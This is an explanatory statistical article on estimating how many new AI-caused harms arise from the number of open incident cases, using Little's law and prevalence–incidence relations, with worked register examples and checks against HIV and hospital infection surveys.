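# Estimating the rate of new AI-caused harms from the number of open cases

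## Open cases, new cases and the formula that links them

Regulators, researchers and companies keep records of harms that AI systems cause or help to cause, such as crashes of automated cars or fake sexual images of real people. The easiest number to take from these records is often the count of cases open today. Suppose a regulator has 120 AI incident files open and wants to know how many new incidents arise each month. The count alone is not enough to work this out, because the regulator could be receiving 120 new incidents a month and closing each file after a month, or 10 a month and closing each file after a year.

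The number of open cases is a stock, measured at one moment, while the number of new incidents is a flow, measured per day, month or year. Epidemiologists make the same distinction between prevalence (how many people have a disease on a given day) and incidence (how fast people develop it). Calculating the flow from the stock also requires knowing how long a case stays open.

An open case is a harm or incident that has begun, or that someone has filed, and that is not yet over or closed. A snapshot is a count of the cases open at one moment. Let P stand for the number of cases open at the snapshot, λ (lambda) for the rate of new cases, and μ (mu) for the mean duration of all cases that arise, from start to end. Queueing textbooks often use μ for a rate of service, the inverse of a duration; below it always means a duration. A steady state is a situation in which the rate of new cases and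 the spread of durations have stayed constant for longer than the longest cases last. In a steady state, on average,

P = λμ, and therefore λ = P/μ.

The snapshot estimate of the rate is P/μ. If the regulator's files stay open for 40 days on average, the estimate is 120/40 = 3 new cases a day, or 90 in a 30-day month.

The formula is useful to people who know how many cases are open but not when each one began, such as an outsider reading a published figure or a survey team that records only who is affected today. They must get μ from another source. A regulator whose files all carry opening dates doesn't need the formula, because it can count last month's new files.

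### Two ways to derive it

The shorter derivation uses the fact that in a steady state, the number of open cases has no tendency to rise or fall, so cases start and end at the same average rate. Cases start at a rate of λ a day. If P cases are open and a case lasts μ days on average, then P/μ cases end each day on average, so λ = P/μ. For example, if 120 cases are open and a case lasts 40 days on average, about three cases end and three new ones start each day.

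In a steady state, if cases last 40 days on average, one in 40 open cases ends each day. This is obvious only if every open case has the same chance of ending tomorrow, whatever its age, which is rarely true. Most cases might close within a week while a few stay open for a year. Showing that the rule also holds in such situations takes a second argument.

A horizontal bar on a timeline can represent each case, running from the day the case starts to the day it ends. *Incidence rates in dynamic populations* (Vandenbroucke and Pearce, 2012) uses a drawing of this kind to teach incidence rates. In its example, twelve people are aged 30 at some time during a year, and six of them are aged 30 on any one day. Adding up the lengths of the twelve bars gives six person-years, and so does multiplying six people by one year.

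The same double count works for files. One case open for one day is one case-day. Take a stretch of T days in which N cases start. Adding up the case-days date by date gives the average number open times T. Adding them up bar by bar gives N times μ. Both sums measure the same area, so

P × T = N × μ, and dividing by T gives P = (N/T) × μ = λμ.

If 300 files are each open for 40 days over a 100-day period, they add up to 12,000 case-days, or an average of 120 open files at a time. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, attributes the relation to the fact that the same total gives both averages: dividing it by the number of files gives the average time open, and dividing it by the number of days gives the average number open. Similarly, each customer in a queue adds one to the number of people waiting and also adds to the total minutes waited.

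Some bars extend beyond the window because those cases opened before it began or were still open when it ended. A supermarket is empty when it opens and when it closes, so no bar extends beyond the day, and Little proves that the equation is then exact for that day, however unevenly the customers arrive. A register of harms is hardly ever empty. Little has an exact equation for that situation too, but in it the rate includes the items already present at the start, and the duration includes only time inside the window.

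That version would mislead a regulator who took it for an estimate of new incidents. Suppose the number of open files stays at 120 throughout a 30-day month in which 90 new ones arrive. The window then includes 210 files, or 7 a day, and each is open for an average of about 17.1 days of the month. Multiplying 7 by 17.1 gives the correct 120 open files, but only 3 new files arrive each day. In a steady state, λ can still mean the rate of new files, because the case-days that old files add during the window match, on average, those that new files add after it ends. Outside a steady state, the two amounts may differ. Kim and Whitt (2013), in *Statistical Analysis with Little's Law*, show how to estimate and remove the resulting bias, and they recommend confidence intervals for any estimate from a finite record.

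### Chance variation in a single count

Both derivations apply to the average number of open cases, but a single snapshot may fall above or below that average. If cases arise at random and independently of one another, and no case has to wait for another to finish, the number open at any moment has a Poisson distribution (Eick, Massey and Whitt, 1993, *The Physics of the Mt/G/∞ Queue*). The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the standard deviation of a count near 120 is about √120, or 11. A 95 percent range is 120 plus or minus 1.96 times that, or roughly 98 to 142 open cases. Dividing by 40 days gives about 2.5 to 3.5 new cases a day, provided that the regulator knows μ exactly.

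If cases are independent, the relative error depends only on how many are open. It is plus or minus 18 percent for 120 open cases, 6 percent for 1,200 and 57 percent for 12. Clustering increases the error. If each faulty software release leads to four cases that open and close together, 120 open cases amount to only 30 independent events, and the range doubles in width to about 1.9 to 4.1 new cases a day.

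### The relation in queueing theory and epidemiology

William Farr, a founder of medical statistics, made early use of the formula in *On Prognosis* (1838), where he tabulated sickness among Indian troops of the Madras army. For cholera the table lists 2,142 cases, 41 years of sick time and a mean duration of 7 days, which is the sick time (14,965 days) divided by the number of cases. Farr had no direct measure of sick time, so he added up the numbers sick on 31 December in four successive years, and he conceded that accuracy would have required monthly counts. For apoplexy that sum was 3, so the mean of 14 days in the table depends on three men.

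In queueing theory the relation is Little's law, L = λW, where L is the average number of items in a system, λ the average rate at which items arrive, and W the average time an item spends there. Philip Morse invited readers of his 1958 textbook to look for a situation in which it failed, and John Little published a general proof in 1961. In 1980, Freeman and Hutchison set out the epidemiological version, which assumes a steady state and uses different terms for the same quantities.

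| Symbol | Epidemiology | Queueing theory | Manufacturing | Regulator's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | prevalence, as a number | L, number in the system | work in process | 120 open files |
| λ | incidence | λ, arrival rate | throughput | 3 new files a day |
| μ | mean duration | W, mean time in the system | cycle time | 40 days |

Little and Graves (2008) point out in *Little's Law* that the law is a theorem, so nobody has to collect data to test it. Its assumptions may still not fit a particular set of records. One of their examples estimates the rate of new arrivals from the open count and the mean duration, as a regulator would. An estate agent reports that a house takes 120 days to sell, and the classified advertisements show 25 houses for sale on average, so about 75 houses a year come onto the market. In the example, the selling time has been fairly stable for a decade, and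 the 25 is an average over a year in which the count stayed between 20 and 30. A regulator with one day's count and last year's mean duration has weaker grounds for such an estimate.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has used the same division to estimate new sexually transmitted infections. For 2016, Rowley, Vander Hoorn and colleagues (2019), in *Chlamydia, gonorrhoea, trichomoniasis and syphilis*, divided prevalence by mean duration in every region except high-income North America, where they used published estimates. They estimated 376.4 million new infections that year. Roughly four times as many people had chlamydia as gonorrhoea, but chlamydia caused only about one and a half times as many new infections (127.2 million against 86.9 million) because gonorrhoea has a shorter duration. Comparing the two by open cases alone would therefore greatly understate gonorrhoea's share of new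 infections.

The WHO team allowed for an error of a third in either direction in the durations. The same allowance on the regulator's 40 days gives a range of 2.25 to 4.5 new cases a day, which is wider than the range produced by chance variation in the count. For a count of this size, measuring μ is therefore likely to improve the estimate more than taking a second snapshot.

Estimates of type 1 diabetes use the formula to calculate existing cases from new ones. In *Type 1 diabetes in 2017*, Green, Hede and colleagues (2021) took incidence rates in children from published studies and scaled them to adults with ratios from Danish data. They then multiplied the new cases by the number of years that people live with the disease. Under the best conditions, that is 60.4 years for someone diagnosed before the age of 15 and 8.5 years for someone diagnosed at 65 or later. The team used lower figures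 for countries with high child mortality. They estimated 234,710 new cases in 2017 and 9,004,610 people living with the disease, a ratio of about 38 years. When they dropped the adjustment for child mortality, the number of new cases stayed the same but the number of existing cases rose by 16 percent, because the same patients were assumed to live longer. A regulator's count of open cases can also rise without any increase in incidents if cases stay open longer.

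Green and colleagues call their totals tentative because incidence is rising in much of the world and survival is improving, both of which break the steady state. Later figures support their caution. *The T1D Index*, a project whose model does not depend on that one multiplication, put the number of people with the disease in 2021 at 8.4 million. *Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, reports the same total and about 0.5 million new cases that year. The two estimates of how many people have the disease are within 7 percent of each other, but those of new cases per year differ by a factor of two. The number of people with the disease has also kept growing. *Magnesium and Diabetes*, another review, cites International Diabetes Federation figures of 8.4 million for 2021 and 9.5 million for 2025. If those totals are comparable, new cases exceeded deaths among patients by more than a quarter of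 a million a year.

Long durations also make it harder to learn about recent cases from the number of open ones. People live with HIV for many years, so the number infected today includes both last month's infections and those from a decade ago. Kaplan and Brookmeyer (1999), in *Snapshot Estimators of Recent HIV Incidence Rates*, used a single sample taken at one time, but added information on markers that change in a known way after infection, such as the count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. For chronic diseases in general, Brinks and Landwehr (2015), in *A new relation between prevalence and incidence of a chronic disease*, derived incidence from prevalence broken down by age. Both methods supplement the count of open cases with some information about when those cases began.

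### Why the spread of durations drops out

Each bar adds only its length to the sum of case-days, so for a given number of cases, the total depends only on their mean length. Little and Graves illustrate this with a maternity ward that admits five mothers a day. Nine in ten stay for 2 days and the rest stay for 7 days on average, so the mean stay is 2.5 days and the ward holds an average of 12.5 mothers. That average would be the same if every mother stayed exactly 2.5 days.

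The time that incident files stay open can vary far more. In one hypothetical register, every file stays open for 40 days, while in another, 90 percent of files close after 10 days and 10 percent after 310. The mean is 40 days in both, and with 3 new files a day both have 120 open on average. In the second register, 93 of those 120 are 310-day files, although these make up only 10 percent of new files. This over-representation of long cases, called length bias, is a problem for anyone measuring μ from the open files.

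The spread of durations matters when the system is not in a steady state. Eick, Massey and Whitt show that when the arrival rate changes over time, the average number present depends on the whole distribution of durations, not only on its mean.

### Shares of a population

Surveys often report the share of people affected instead of the number. For the next few lines let P be that proportion, and let λ be the rate of new cases per unaffected person. Only unaffected people can become new cases, so for each member of the population cases start at a rate of λ(1 − P) and end at a rate of P/μ. In a steady state the two are equal, which gives

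P/(1 − P) = λμ.

*Measures and models for causal inference in cross-sectional studies* gives the same relation solved for the rate, λ = P/((1 − P)μ). Leaving out the factor 1 − P understates the rate by a fraction equal to P. If 120 people in a million are affected, the error is 0.012 percent, which is negligible beside the 18 percent error from chance. If a tenth of the population is affected, the error is 10 percent. The correction applies only to a rate per unaffected person. The total number of new cases per day is still the number of people affected divided by μ, however common the harm.

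### Conditions for using the formula

The estimate of 3 new cases a day is only as good as five assumptions behind it.

1. The rate of new cases has been constant. When harms are growing, many open cases date from a time when fewer arose, and P/μ falls short of the current rate. Kim and Whitt (2013), in *Estimating Waiting Times with the Time-Varying Little's Law*, report significant bias in the corresponding estimate of waiting times when arrival rates vary and durations are long.

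2. The spread of durations has been constant. If the regulator hires staff and every file now closes in half the time, the open count settles at 60 while incidents still arise at 3 a day. Anyone who divides 60 by the old mean of 40 days gets 1.5. A surge of new files can have the opposite effect, since an overworked staff takes longer over each one.

3. The record is older than its longest cases. In the mixed register with files of 10 and 310 days, a count taken 100 days after the register began would find 27 short files and 30 long ones. The estimate would be 57/40, or 1.4 a day, less than half the true rate. A register in which every file lasts 40 days would already have reached its full 120.

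4. The snapshot includes every open case. If a quarter of the open cases are missing because victims have not reported them yet, the estimate is a quarter too low. A case that appears twice inflates it in the same way.

5. P and μ use the same start and the same end. A fake image might stay online for 5 days while the file about it stays open for 40. Dividing 120 open files by 5 days would give 24 new cases a day, eight times the true figure. The regulator can count open files and divide by the mean life of a file, or count images still online and divide by the mean time online, but cannot take one number from each.

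## A constructed register: what the open count measures when harms are growing

The formula λ = P/μ assumes that new cases arise at a constant rate, which is unlikely for harms from a technology whose use is spreading. An invented register of AI incidents shows how large the error can be, because we choose its true rate.

Staff enter every incident in this register on the day it begins and close it on the day the harm ends. (Real registers, such as the AI Incident Database, have reporting delays.) Incidents last six months on average, and the spread of durations never changes. The only departure from a steady state is that the rate of new cases has long been doubling every six months. It reaches 100 a month on the day of the snapshot, and an outsider tries to estimate that rate from the open count and the six-month mean.

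### Adding up the open cases by age

If every incident lasted exactly six months, the open cases would be those that began in the past six months. The register received 53, 60, 67, 75, 84 and 94 new cases in those months, so 433 would be open. Dividing 433 by 6 gives 72 a month, which is the average rate over the half-year. This is 28 percent below the current rate of 100 a month, which was reached only at the end of the last month.

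Real incidents vary in length. Let S(a) be the share of cases still open a months after they start. The simplest pattern with variation is the exponential distribution, in which every open case has the same chance of ending in the coming month, however long it has been open. With a mean of six months, half of all cases end within 4.2 months and 14 percent last more than a year. The open cases then break down by starting month as follows.

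| Age at the snapshot | Cases that began | Share still open | Open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 month | 94 | 92% | 87 |
| 1 to 2 months | 84 | 78% | 66 |
| 2 to 3 months | 75 | 66% | 50 |
| 3 to 4 months | 67 | 56% | 37 |
| 4 to 5 months | 60 | 47% | 28 |
| 5 to 6 months | 53 | 40% | 21 |
| over 6 months | 433 | 15% | 65 |

The open cases add up to 354, and 354/6 is 59 a month. The outsider's estimate is now 41 percent too low, although the mean duration and the true rate are the same as before.

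The last column of the table applies a general formula. The expected number of open cases at time t is

P(t) = the sum over all ages a of λ(t − a) × S(a),

where λ(t − a) is the rate of new cases a months before the snapshot. With very short age bands the sum becomes an integral. Whitt (2018), in *Time-Varying Queues*, gives this formula for a queue with unlimited servers, in which every customer goes straight into service. That model suits harms, since one harm doesn't have to wait for another to finish. The expected count is the same if cases arise in clusters.

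If cases are independent, the chance error follows the same rule as in a steady state, which gives about plus or minus 37 on a count of 354, or 10 percent. The 41 percent shortfall is about four times as large, and a bigger register would not reduce it.

The formula also shows what P/μ measures. Adding up S(a) over all ages gives μ, because a case that lasts D months is open at every age from 0 to D. If λ is constant, the formula therefore reduces to P = λμ. If λ varies, dividing both sides by μ gives

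P/μ = the sum over all ages a of λ(t − a) × S(a)/μ.

The weights S(a)/μ add up to one, so P/μ is a weighted average of past rates. Recent rates get the most weight, because S(a) can only fall as cases age. With exponential durations averaging six months, 15 percent of the weight falls on the latest month and 14 percent on rates more than a year old. When harms have been growing, every past rate is below the current one, so P/μ is also below the current rate.

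### The lag when the rate rises in a straight line

Suppose that the rate had instead risen by 2 a month every month, up to the same 100. Along a straight line, the average of the past rates equals the rate at the average age, so P/μ equals the true rate at some earlier date. To find how much earlier, take the average of a with the weights S(a)/μ. A case of length D is open at all ages from 0 to D, and those ages add up to D²/2. Averaging over cases and dividing by μ gives

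lag = E[D²]/(2μ),

where E[D²] is the mean of the squared durations. The result comes from *The Physics of the Mt/G/∞ Queue*. HIV researchers face the same problem when they estimate new infections from a single survey. They use the term "shadow" for how far back in time such a survey measures the rate, as in *Identification and validation of a multi‐assay algorithm for cross‐sectional HIV incidence estimation*.

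Because the lag depends on squared durations, registers with the same mean can have very different lags. In every row below, the true rate is 100 a month and the mean duration is six months.

| Durations | Lag | Open cases | Estimate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| all exactly 6 months | 3 months | 564 | 94 |
| exponential | 6 months | 528 | 88 |
| 90% last 2 months, 10% last 42 months | 15 months | 420 | 70 |

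The spread of durations can be ignored in a steady state only because every past month produced the same number of cases. In the mixed register of the last row, 42-month cases would make up 70 percent of the open count in a steady state, and those open at any given time would have begun an average of 21 months before. When harms are growing, fewer cases began that long ago, so fewer are open now.

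When the rate rises to a peak and then falls, the open count peaks later by roughly the same lag, as Whitt explains. With exponential durations averaging six months, the number of open incidents would keep rising for about six months after new incidents began to decline. The peak of P/μ would also be lower than the true peak, because P/μ is an average that includes the lower rates before the peak.

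The lagged figure is the right one for some purposes. To decide how many staff a call centre needs, engineers divide the expected number of calls in progress by the mean length of a call, which gives the same quantity as the snapshot estimate. They use this in place of the current arrival rate because the work on hand includes calls that arrived earlier. Whitt reports that this is much more accurate than using the current rate when service times are long. A regulator could likewise use P/μ to plan next month's caseload, even when it is a poor estimate of new harms.

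### Exponential growth

If the rate of a harm doubles every six months, its rate *a* months before the snapshot was λe^(−r*a*), where λ is the current rate and r is the growth rate, (ln 2)/6, or 0.1155 per month. The number of open cases is λ times the sum of e^(−r*a*)S(*a*) over all ages.

If durations are exponential, S(a) = e^(−a/μ), and the sum (as an integral) is μ/(1 + rμ). If every case lasts exactly μ, S(a) is 1 up to age μ and 0 afterwards, and the sum is (1 − e^(−rμ))/r. Dividing by μ gives the ratio of the snapshot estimate to the true rate:

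- exponential durations: 1/(1 + rμ)
- fixed durations: (1 − e^(−rμ))/(rμ)

The next table applies both to a harm that doubles every six months and now causes 100 new cases a month.

| Mean duration | Open cases, exponential | Estimate per month, exponential | Shortfall, exponential | Shortfall, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90 | 90 | 10% | 6% |
| 3 months | 223 | 74 | 26% | 15% |
| 6 months | 354 | 59 | 41% | 28% |
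| 12 months | 503 | 42 | 58% | 46% |
| 24 months | 636 | 27 | 73% | 66% |

Both ratios depend only on rμ, which is proportional to the mean case duration divided by the harm's doubling time. If durations are exponential, a harm that doubles every two months and whose cases last two months on average has the same 41 percent shortfall as one where both figures are six months. The estimate is then within 10 percent of the true rate only if the mean duration is less than about a sixth of the doubling time.

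Call centres usually meet a condition of this kind. *Coping with Time-Varying Demand When Setting Staffing Requirements for a Service System* (Green, Kolesar and Whitt, 2006) gives an example in which calls last about six minutes while the arrival rate changes over hours. At 2,000 calls an hour, the steady-state formula gives 200 calls in progress, and recalculating it for each moment of the day works well. The open count is much further from a steady state when incidents stay open for half a year and their cause doubles in frequency over that time.

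For any spread of durations, the ratio is (1 − E[e^(−rD)])/(rμ), where E[e^(−rD)] is the mean of e^(−rD) over all cases. In the mixed register with 2-month and 42-month cases, this gives 247 open cases and an estimate of 41 a month, 59 percent too low. *The Physics of the Mt/G/∞ Queue* shows that, in general, when arrivals have been rising, more variable durations lead to a smaller expected count. Fixed durations therefore give the smallest error. An outsider who knows that a harm doubles every six months and that cases last six months on average can conclude that P/μ is at least 28 percent too low. The exact error depends on the spread, and an extreme enough spread could bring the estimate close to zero.

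While growth continues at the same pace, the percentage error stays the same, so the open count also doubles every six months. The outsider would estimate the growth rate correctly, even though the estimated number of new cases would be too low. Comparisons between harms are less reliable. If two harms each cause 100 new cases a month and both double every six months, but one lasts a month on average and the other a year, the estimates are 90 and 42 new cases a month, assuming exponentially distributed durations. The longer-lasting harm would appear to arise less than half as often.

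When a harm is declining, the estimate is too high because most of the open cases date from a time when the harm was more common. The error can be much larger than when a harm is growing. Suppose the rate has been halving every six months and is now 100 a month. If case durations are exponentially distributed with a mean of six months, 1,955 cases are open and the estimate is 326 a month. If every case lasts exactly six months, the estimate is 144 a month.

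### Sudden stops and starts

Suppose that the register has been in a steady state with 100 new cases a month, exponentially distributed durations averaging six months, and 600 cases open. A developer then repairs the fault behind all of these incidents, and new cases stop. Six months later, 221 cases are still open, so the estimate is 37 new cases a month when the true rate is zero. Someone judging the repair by this estimate would conclude that it had reduced new cases by only 63 percent. After a year, the estimate is still 14 a month.

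When a harm is new, the error is in the opposite direction, and the estimate is too low. If incidents of a new kind begin at a constant 100 a month, 379 are open after six months, and the estimate is 63 a month. It rises to 86 after a year and 95 after 18 months. In general, the estimate equals the true rate multiplied by the share of the weights S(a)/μ at ages up to the time since the harm first appeared. This follows from a formula in Whitt for a system that starts empty.

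With fixed durations, the estimate would be exactly right after six months in both situations, but in the mixed register it would take 42 months. Six months after a constant rate of 100 a month began, the mixed register would have 240 open cases, giving an estimate of 40 a month. After a year, the estimate would still be only 50. Outsiders would have to wait longer for a usable figure because of the long cases, which make up a tenth of new incidents.

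### A check against HIV infections

In HIV research, estimates from open cases can be compared with directly counted infections during a period when the infection rate changed. The BED assay is a blood test that measures what proportion of a person's antibodies target HIV. That proportion rises after infection, so a low value indicates a recent infection. People stay below the chosen threshold for 152 days on average. An open case here is an infected person who is still below the threshold, and dividing the number of open cases by 152 days gives an estimate of new infections per day.

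McNicholl, McDougal and colleagues (2011), in *Assessment of BED HIV-1 Incidence Assay in Seroconverter Cohorts*, applied the test to stored blood from groups in Thailand whose members had been tested for HIV repeatedly. One group was 1,209 people in Bangkok who injected drugs and had no sign of infection when they enrolled. Over the first eight months, direct counting gave 7.91 new infections per 100 person-years, while the snapshot estimate from the end of that period was 5.22.

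The direct rate had fallen during those months, from 9.49 in the first four to 5.00 in the second four. The snapshot was close to the later figure, as expected, because it averages over roughly the previous five months. Chance could also explain the gap, because the 95 percent ranges overlap widely (5.68 to 10.15 for direct counting and 4.65 to 9.87 for the snapshot).

Researchers who use such tests can change μ by moving the threshold. In *Estimating the distribution of the window period for recent HIV infections*, Sweeting, De Angelis and colleagues (2010) write that a short window leaves few people to count, while a long one makes the assumption of a constant rate implausible. They also want to avoid a window with a long tail, because the rate has to be constant for as long as the longest case lasts. They therefore recommend choosing the threshold from the whole distribution of durations,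 instead of the usual practice of choosing it for how accurately the test sorts individuals into recent and older infections.

Staff who keep an incident register could make a similar choice if every case passes through a short early stage. Suppose they give each new incident a first review, and review times are exponentially distributed with a mean of half a month. In the register that doubles every six months, about 47 cases would be under review at the snapshot. Dividing by half a month gives about 95 new cases a month, which is only 5 percent too low, but a count of 47 has a chance error of about 28 percent. Counting all 354 open cases reduces the chance error to 10 percent but raises the shortfall to 41 percent.

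### Different histories behind the same count

An open count of 354 and a mean duration of six months are equally compatible with a constant rate of 59 new cases a month and with a rate that has been doubling every six months and has reached 100 a month.

The open count can also rise because incidents last longer. If the steady register with 600 open cases settles some years later at 1,200, the rate may have doubled to 200 a month, or incidents may still arise at 100 a month but last twice as long on average.

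The number of cases that close each month would show whether the rate of new harms has doubled or cases are lasting longer. If the rate has doubled, closures climb from 100 a month to 200. If instead each open case has become half as likely to close in any given month, closures drop at once from 100 to 50 and then climb back to 100.

### Adding closures to the change in the count

A register that records closures can work out its new cases without assuming a steady state or knowing any durations. Over any period,

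new cases = cases closed + change in the open count.

In the register that doubles every six months, with exponential durations, open cases rose by 38 in the month before the snapshot, from 316 to 354, and 56 cases closed. New cases therefore numbered 38 + 56 = 94, which is correct. This total includes incidents that began and ended within the month, because each adds one to the closures. It covers the whole month, so it is slightly below the rate of 100 a month reached on the last day.

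The equation requires a record of every way a case can leave the open count. If staff transferred ten old files to another agency and didn't list them as closures, the calculation would give 84 new cases. A reopened file would count as a new case unless staff marked it as reopened.

This accounting also explains why the snapshot estimate is too low. With exponential durations averaging six months, open cases end at a rate of one-sixth a month, so P/μ equals the current rate of closures. At the snapshot, 100 cases a month are starting and 59 are ending, so the estimate leaves out the 41 a month by which the open count is growing.

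If closures are not public, an outsider with exponential durations can replace them with P/μ. The equation becomes

λ = dP/dt + P/μ,

where dP/dt is the rate at which the open count is changing. It requires two snapshots as well as the mean duration. The change from 316 to 354 is 38, and the average of the two counts divided by 6 is 56, which again gives 94 new cases. When the open count is at its peak, dP/dt is zero and P/μ alone gives the right rate.

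This version is less reliable than counting closures. The difference between two counts varies a lot by chance, and here the 95 percent range is about 70 to 118 new cases. The equation also gives wrong answers for other duration patterns. For the same month, it gives 115 new cases instead of 94 if every incident lasts exactly six months, and 66 in the mixed register.

Another correction is possible if harms have grown exponentially for a long time. The open count doubled from 177 to 354 in six months, so the growth rate r is 0.1155 a month. If durations are exponential, multiplying the snapshot estimate of 59 by 1 + rμ, or 1.69, gives 100. For other durations, λ = rP/(1 − E[e^(−rD)]), which requires the whole distribution of durations. According to *Nonparametric Incidence Estimation From Prevalent Cohort Survival Data* (Carone, Asgharian and Wang, 2009), Alho (1992) extended the relation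 between prevalence, incidence and duration in epidemiology to populations that grow or shrink exponentially.

Two snapshots can be used similarly for chronic diseases, which people usually have until they die. *Surveillance of the Incidence of Non-Communicable Diseases (NCDs) with Sparse Resources*, a simulation study based on Denmark's diabetes registry, derives the rate of new cases at each age from two surveys of how many people have the disease. The method also needs the general death rate between the surveys and the ratio of death rates in people with and without the disease. Without those figures, a small rise in prevalence could mean either few new cases or many deaths among existing ones.

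Kim and Whitt correct the same bias in the opposite direction. They know how many customers are in a call centre and how fast calls arrive, and they want the mean time each customer spends there. To allow for changing arrivals, they fit a straight line or a curve to the arrival data and solve for the mean. The invented register with straight-line growth shows how this works. It has 528 open cases, a rate of 100 a month and an increase of g = 2 a month, and dividing 528 by 100 gives a mean duration of 5.28 months. With exponential durations the count is P = λμ − gμ², so

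2μ² − 100μ + 528 = 0.

The equation has two solutions, 6 and 44 months. The correct one is 6, because the straight line puts the first incident only 50 months before the snapshot, which makes a mean of 44 months impossible here. Kim and Whitt's method reduced the bias in simulations and on call-centre data. A regulator could use it to estimate μ from a period in which the number of new incidents is known, then apply that μ to a later count. This works only if durations have not changed in the meantime.

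### Using start dates

In the register that doubles every six months, anyone with the start dates of all cases, open and closed, can count the 94 incidents that began in the past month. Someone with the start dates of only the open cases can count 87 that are less than a month old. This is much closer to 94 than 59 is, because few incidents end within their first month. Someone who also knows S(a) can correct for the cases that have ended. Of the cases that began three months ago, 61 percent are still open, so each open case represents 1/0.61, or about 1.6, cases that began then. Weighting every open case by 1/S(a) gives 94 new cases for the past month and 53 for the month that began half a year ago.

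Carone and colleagues developed this method for surveys that find people who already have a disease, and used it to study trends in dementia among older Canadians. The method uses the dates when the disease began and follow-up on how long people survive to estimate how the rate of new cases changed over time, then uses the total number of people with the disease to set the level of that rate. It cannot recover rates from further back than the longest possible case lasts, since nobody from that time is left to count. Estimates for distant months also depend on few people. If durations are exponential and average six months, each open case that is a year old represents 7.4 that began at that time.

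Errors in S(a) matter most for older cases. A register with a constant 100 new incidents a month and exponential durations averaging 3.5 months would have the same 354 open cases, with the same spread of ages, as the growing register with a six-month mean, so an outsider could not tell the two apart from the start dates of open cases. Both have 21 open cases between five and six months old, but these remain from 53 incidents in the growing register and 100 in the constant one. Both also have 87 open cases from the latest month, which remain from 94 incidents in the growing register and 100 in the constant one. A count of the youngest open cases therefore gives a good estimate of the current rate even when the outsider assumes the wrong mean duration.

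## Hospital infection surveys: the conversion tested against direct counts

Hospital data can test the snapshot estimate on real harms, because some hospitals both count infected patients on a single day and follow patients over months to record each new infection. These are healthcare-associated infections, which patients acquire through medical care, such as pneumonia from a ventilator or an infected surgical wound. An open case here is a patient in hospital whose infection is active or still under treatment.

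Milenkovic, Markovic-Denic and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Prevalence to Incidence* that following every patient takes staff, continuous training and computer systems that many hospitals lack. A one-day count takes far fewer resources, and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) coordinates such counts across Europe. According to ECDC's *Point prevalence survey of healthcare-associated infections and antimicrobial use*, the 2022–2023 count included 309,504 patients in 1,332 hospitals, and staff counted each ward on a single day. The public mostly hears about the result as a flow, the number of patients affected each year, as in ECDC's press release about the survey, *Each year, 4.3 million patients in hospitals in the EU/EEA are affected*.

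### The Rhame and Sudderth formula

Rhame and Sudderth published the usual conversion in 1981. It gives I, the share of admitted patients who acquire an infection:

I = P × LA/(LN − INT).

Here P is the proportion of patients infected on the survey day. LA is the mean stay of all patients, LN is the mean stay of patients who acquire an infection, and INT is the mean time from their admission to the start of their first infection. LN − INT is therefore the mean time an infected patient remains in hospital after the infection begins, and it serves as the mean duration μ.

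*Converting Incidence and Prevalence Data of Nosocomial Infections* (Gastmeier, Bräuer and colleagues, 2001) reports all four quantities from eight medium-sized hospitals. Its figures show how the formula works in a hospital with 1,000 patients.

1. On the survey day 6.8 percent of patients are infected, which makes 68 open cases.
2. Infected patients stay 22.3 days on average, and their infections begin after 8.2 days. That leaves 14.1 days, so 68/14.1 = 4.8 patients become infected each day.
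3. All patients together stay 9.8 days on average. The same law applied to them gives 1,000/9.8 = 102 admissions a day.
4. Dividing 4.8 by 102 gives 4.7 infected patients per 100 admissions.

The size of the hospital cancels out of the formula. The formula applies P = λμ to both infections and patients, so admissions have to be in a steady state as well. P and LN − INT also don't quite match, because P excludes patients who have recovered but are still in hospital, while LN − INT runs until discharge. If many patients stay on after their treatment ends, the duration is too long and the estimate too low.

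On the survey day, nobody knows when the infected patients will go home, so LN is unknown. The European surveys instead record when each infection began and use the time elapsed since then to estimate the duration of infection. Suetens, Kärki and Plachouras (2024), in *Point prevalence survey of healthcare-associated infections and antimicrobial use*, average the mean and the median of these elapsed times to get the duration. They deliberately keep the confidence intervals wide because they consider the conversion imprecise.

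Nursing homes and other long-term care facilities need a different version, since most residents live there permanently. Suetens, Latour and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of healthcare-associated infections, estimated incidence and composite antimicrobial resistance index*, multiply the prevalence by 365 and divide by the duration in days, with an adjustment for empty beds. They estimate the duration as twice the median elapsed time, reasoning that the typical infection is halfway through at the time of the survey.

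The published totals depend heavily on the duration used. For 2016–2017, the same team estimated that 98,166 hospital patients in the EU and European Economic Area were infected on any given day, and that 3.76 million acquired an infection each year. These figures imply a mean duration of 9.5 days. If the mean were 12 days, the yearly total would be 3.0 million.

### Length bias

A snapshot is more likely to include a long case than a short one, so the cases open on one day are a poor sample for measuring the mean duration μ. Suppose two infections begin each day, one lasting 2 days and the other 18, so the true mean is 10 days. On any given day, 2 short infections and 18 long ones are open, and the formula correctly gives 20/10 = 2 new infections a day.

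A survey team that doesn't know the true mean might follow these 20 patients until they recover. Their infections will last (2 × 2 + 18 × 18)/20 = 16.4 days on average. Dividing 20 by 16.4 gives 1.22 new infections a day, which is 39 percent too low. If the team instead uses how long each infection has lasted by the day of the survey, the mean is 8.2 days, because the survey falls, on average, halfway through an infection. Dividing 20 by 8.2 gives 2.44 a day, which is 22 percent too high.

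In general, let c be the standard deviation of durations divided by their mean. The chance of catching a case is proportional to its length D, so the mean full length of the open cases is E[D²]/μ. Since E[D²] equals μ² plus the variance,

mean full length of open cases = μ(1 + c²), and mean elapsed time = μ(1 + c²)/2.

In the example, the standard deviation is 8 days, so c = 0.8 and the two means are 16.4 and 8.2 days. The mean elapsed time is also the lag in the register with straight-line growth.

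Dividing by the mean elapsed time gives the right rate only if c = 1, as with exponential durations. If every case has the same length, c is 0 and the estimate is twice the true rate. If durations vary more than exponential ones do, even the mean elapsed time is too long, so the estimate is too low. In the constructed register with 2-month and 42-month incidents, c is 2, and dividing by the mean elapsed time of 15 months would give a steady-state estimate 60 percent too low.

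The next table applies the European rules to two sets of infections with a true mean of 10 days.

| Duration used | Half last 2 days, half 18 | Exponential durations |
|---|---|---|
| full length of open cases | 16.4 days, rate 39% too low | 20 days, rate 50% too low |
| mean elapsed time | 8.2 days, rate 22% too high | 10 days, correct |
| average of mean and median elapsed time (hospitals) | 8.1 days, rate 23% too high | 8.5 days, rate 18% too high |
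| twice the median elapsed time (long-term care) | 16 days, rate 38% too low | 13.9 days, rate 28% too low |

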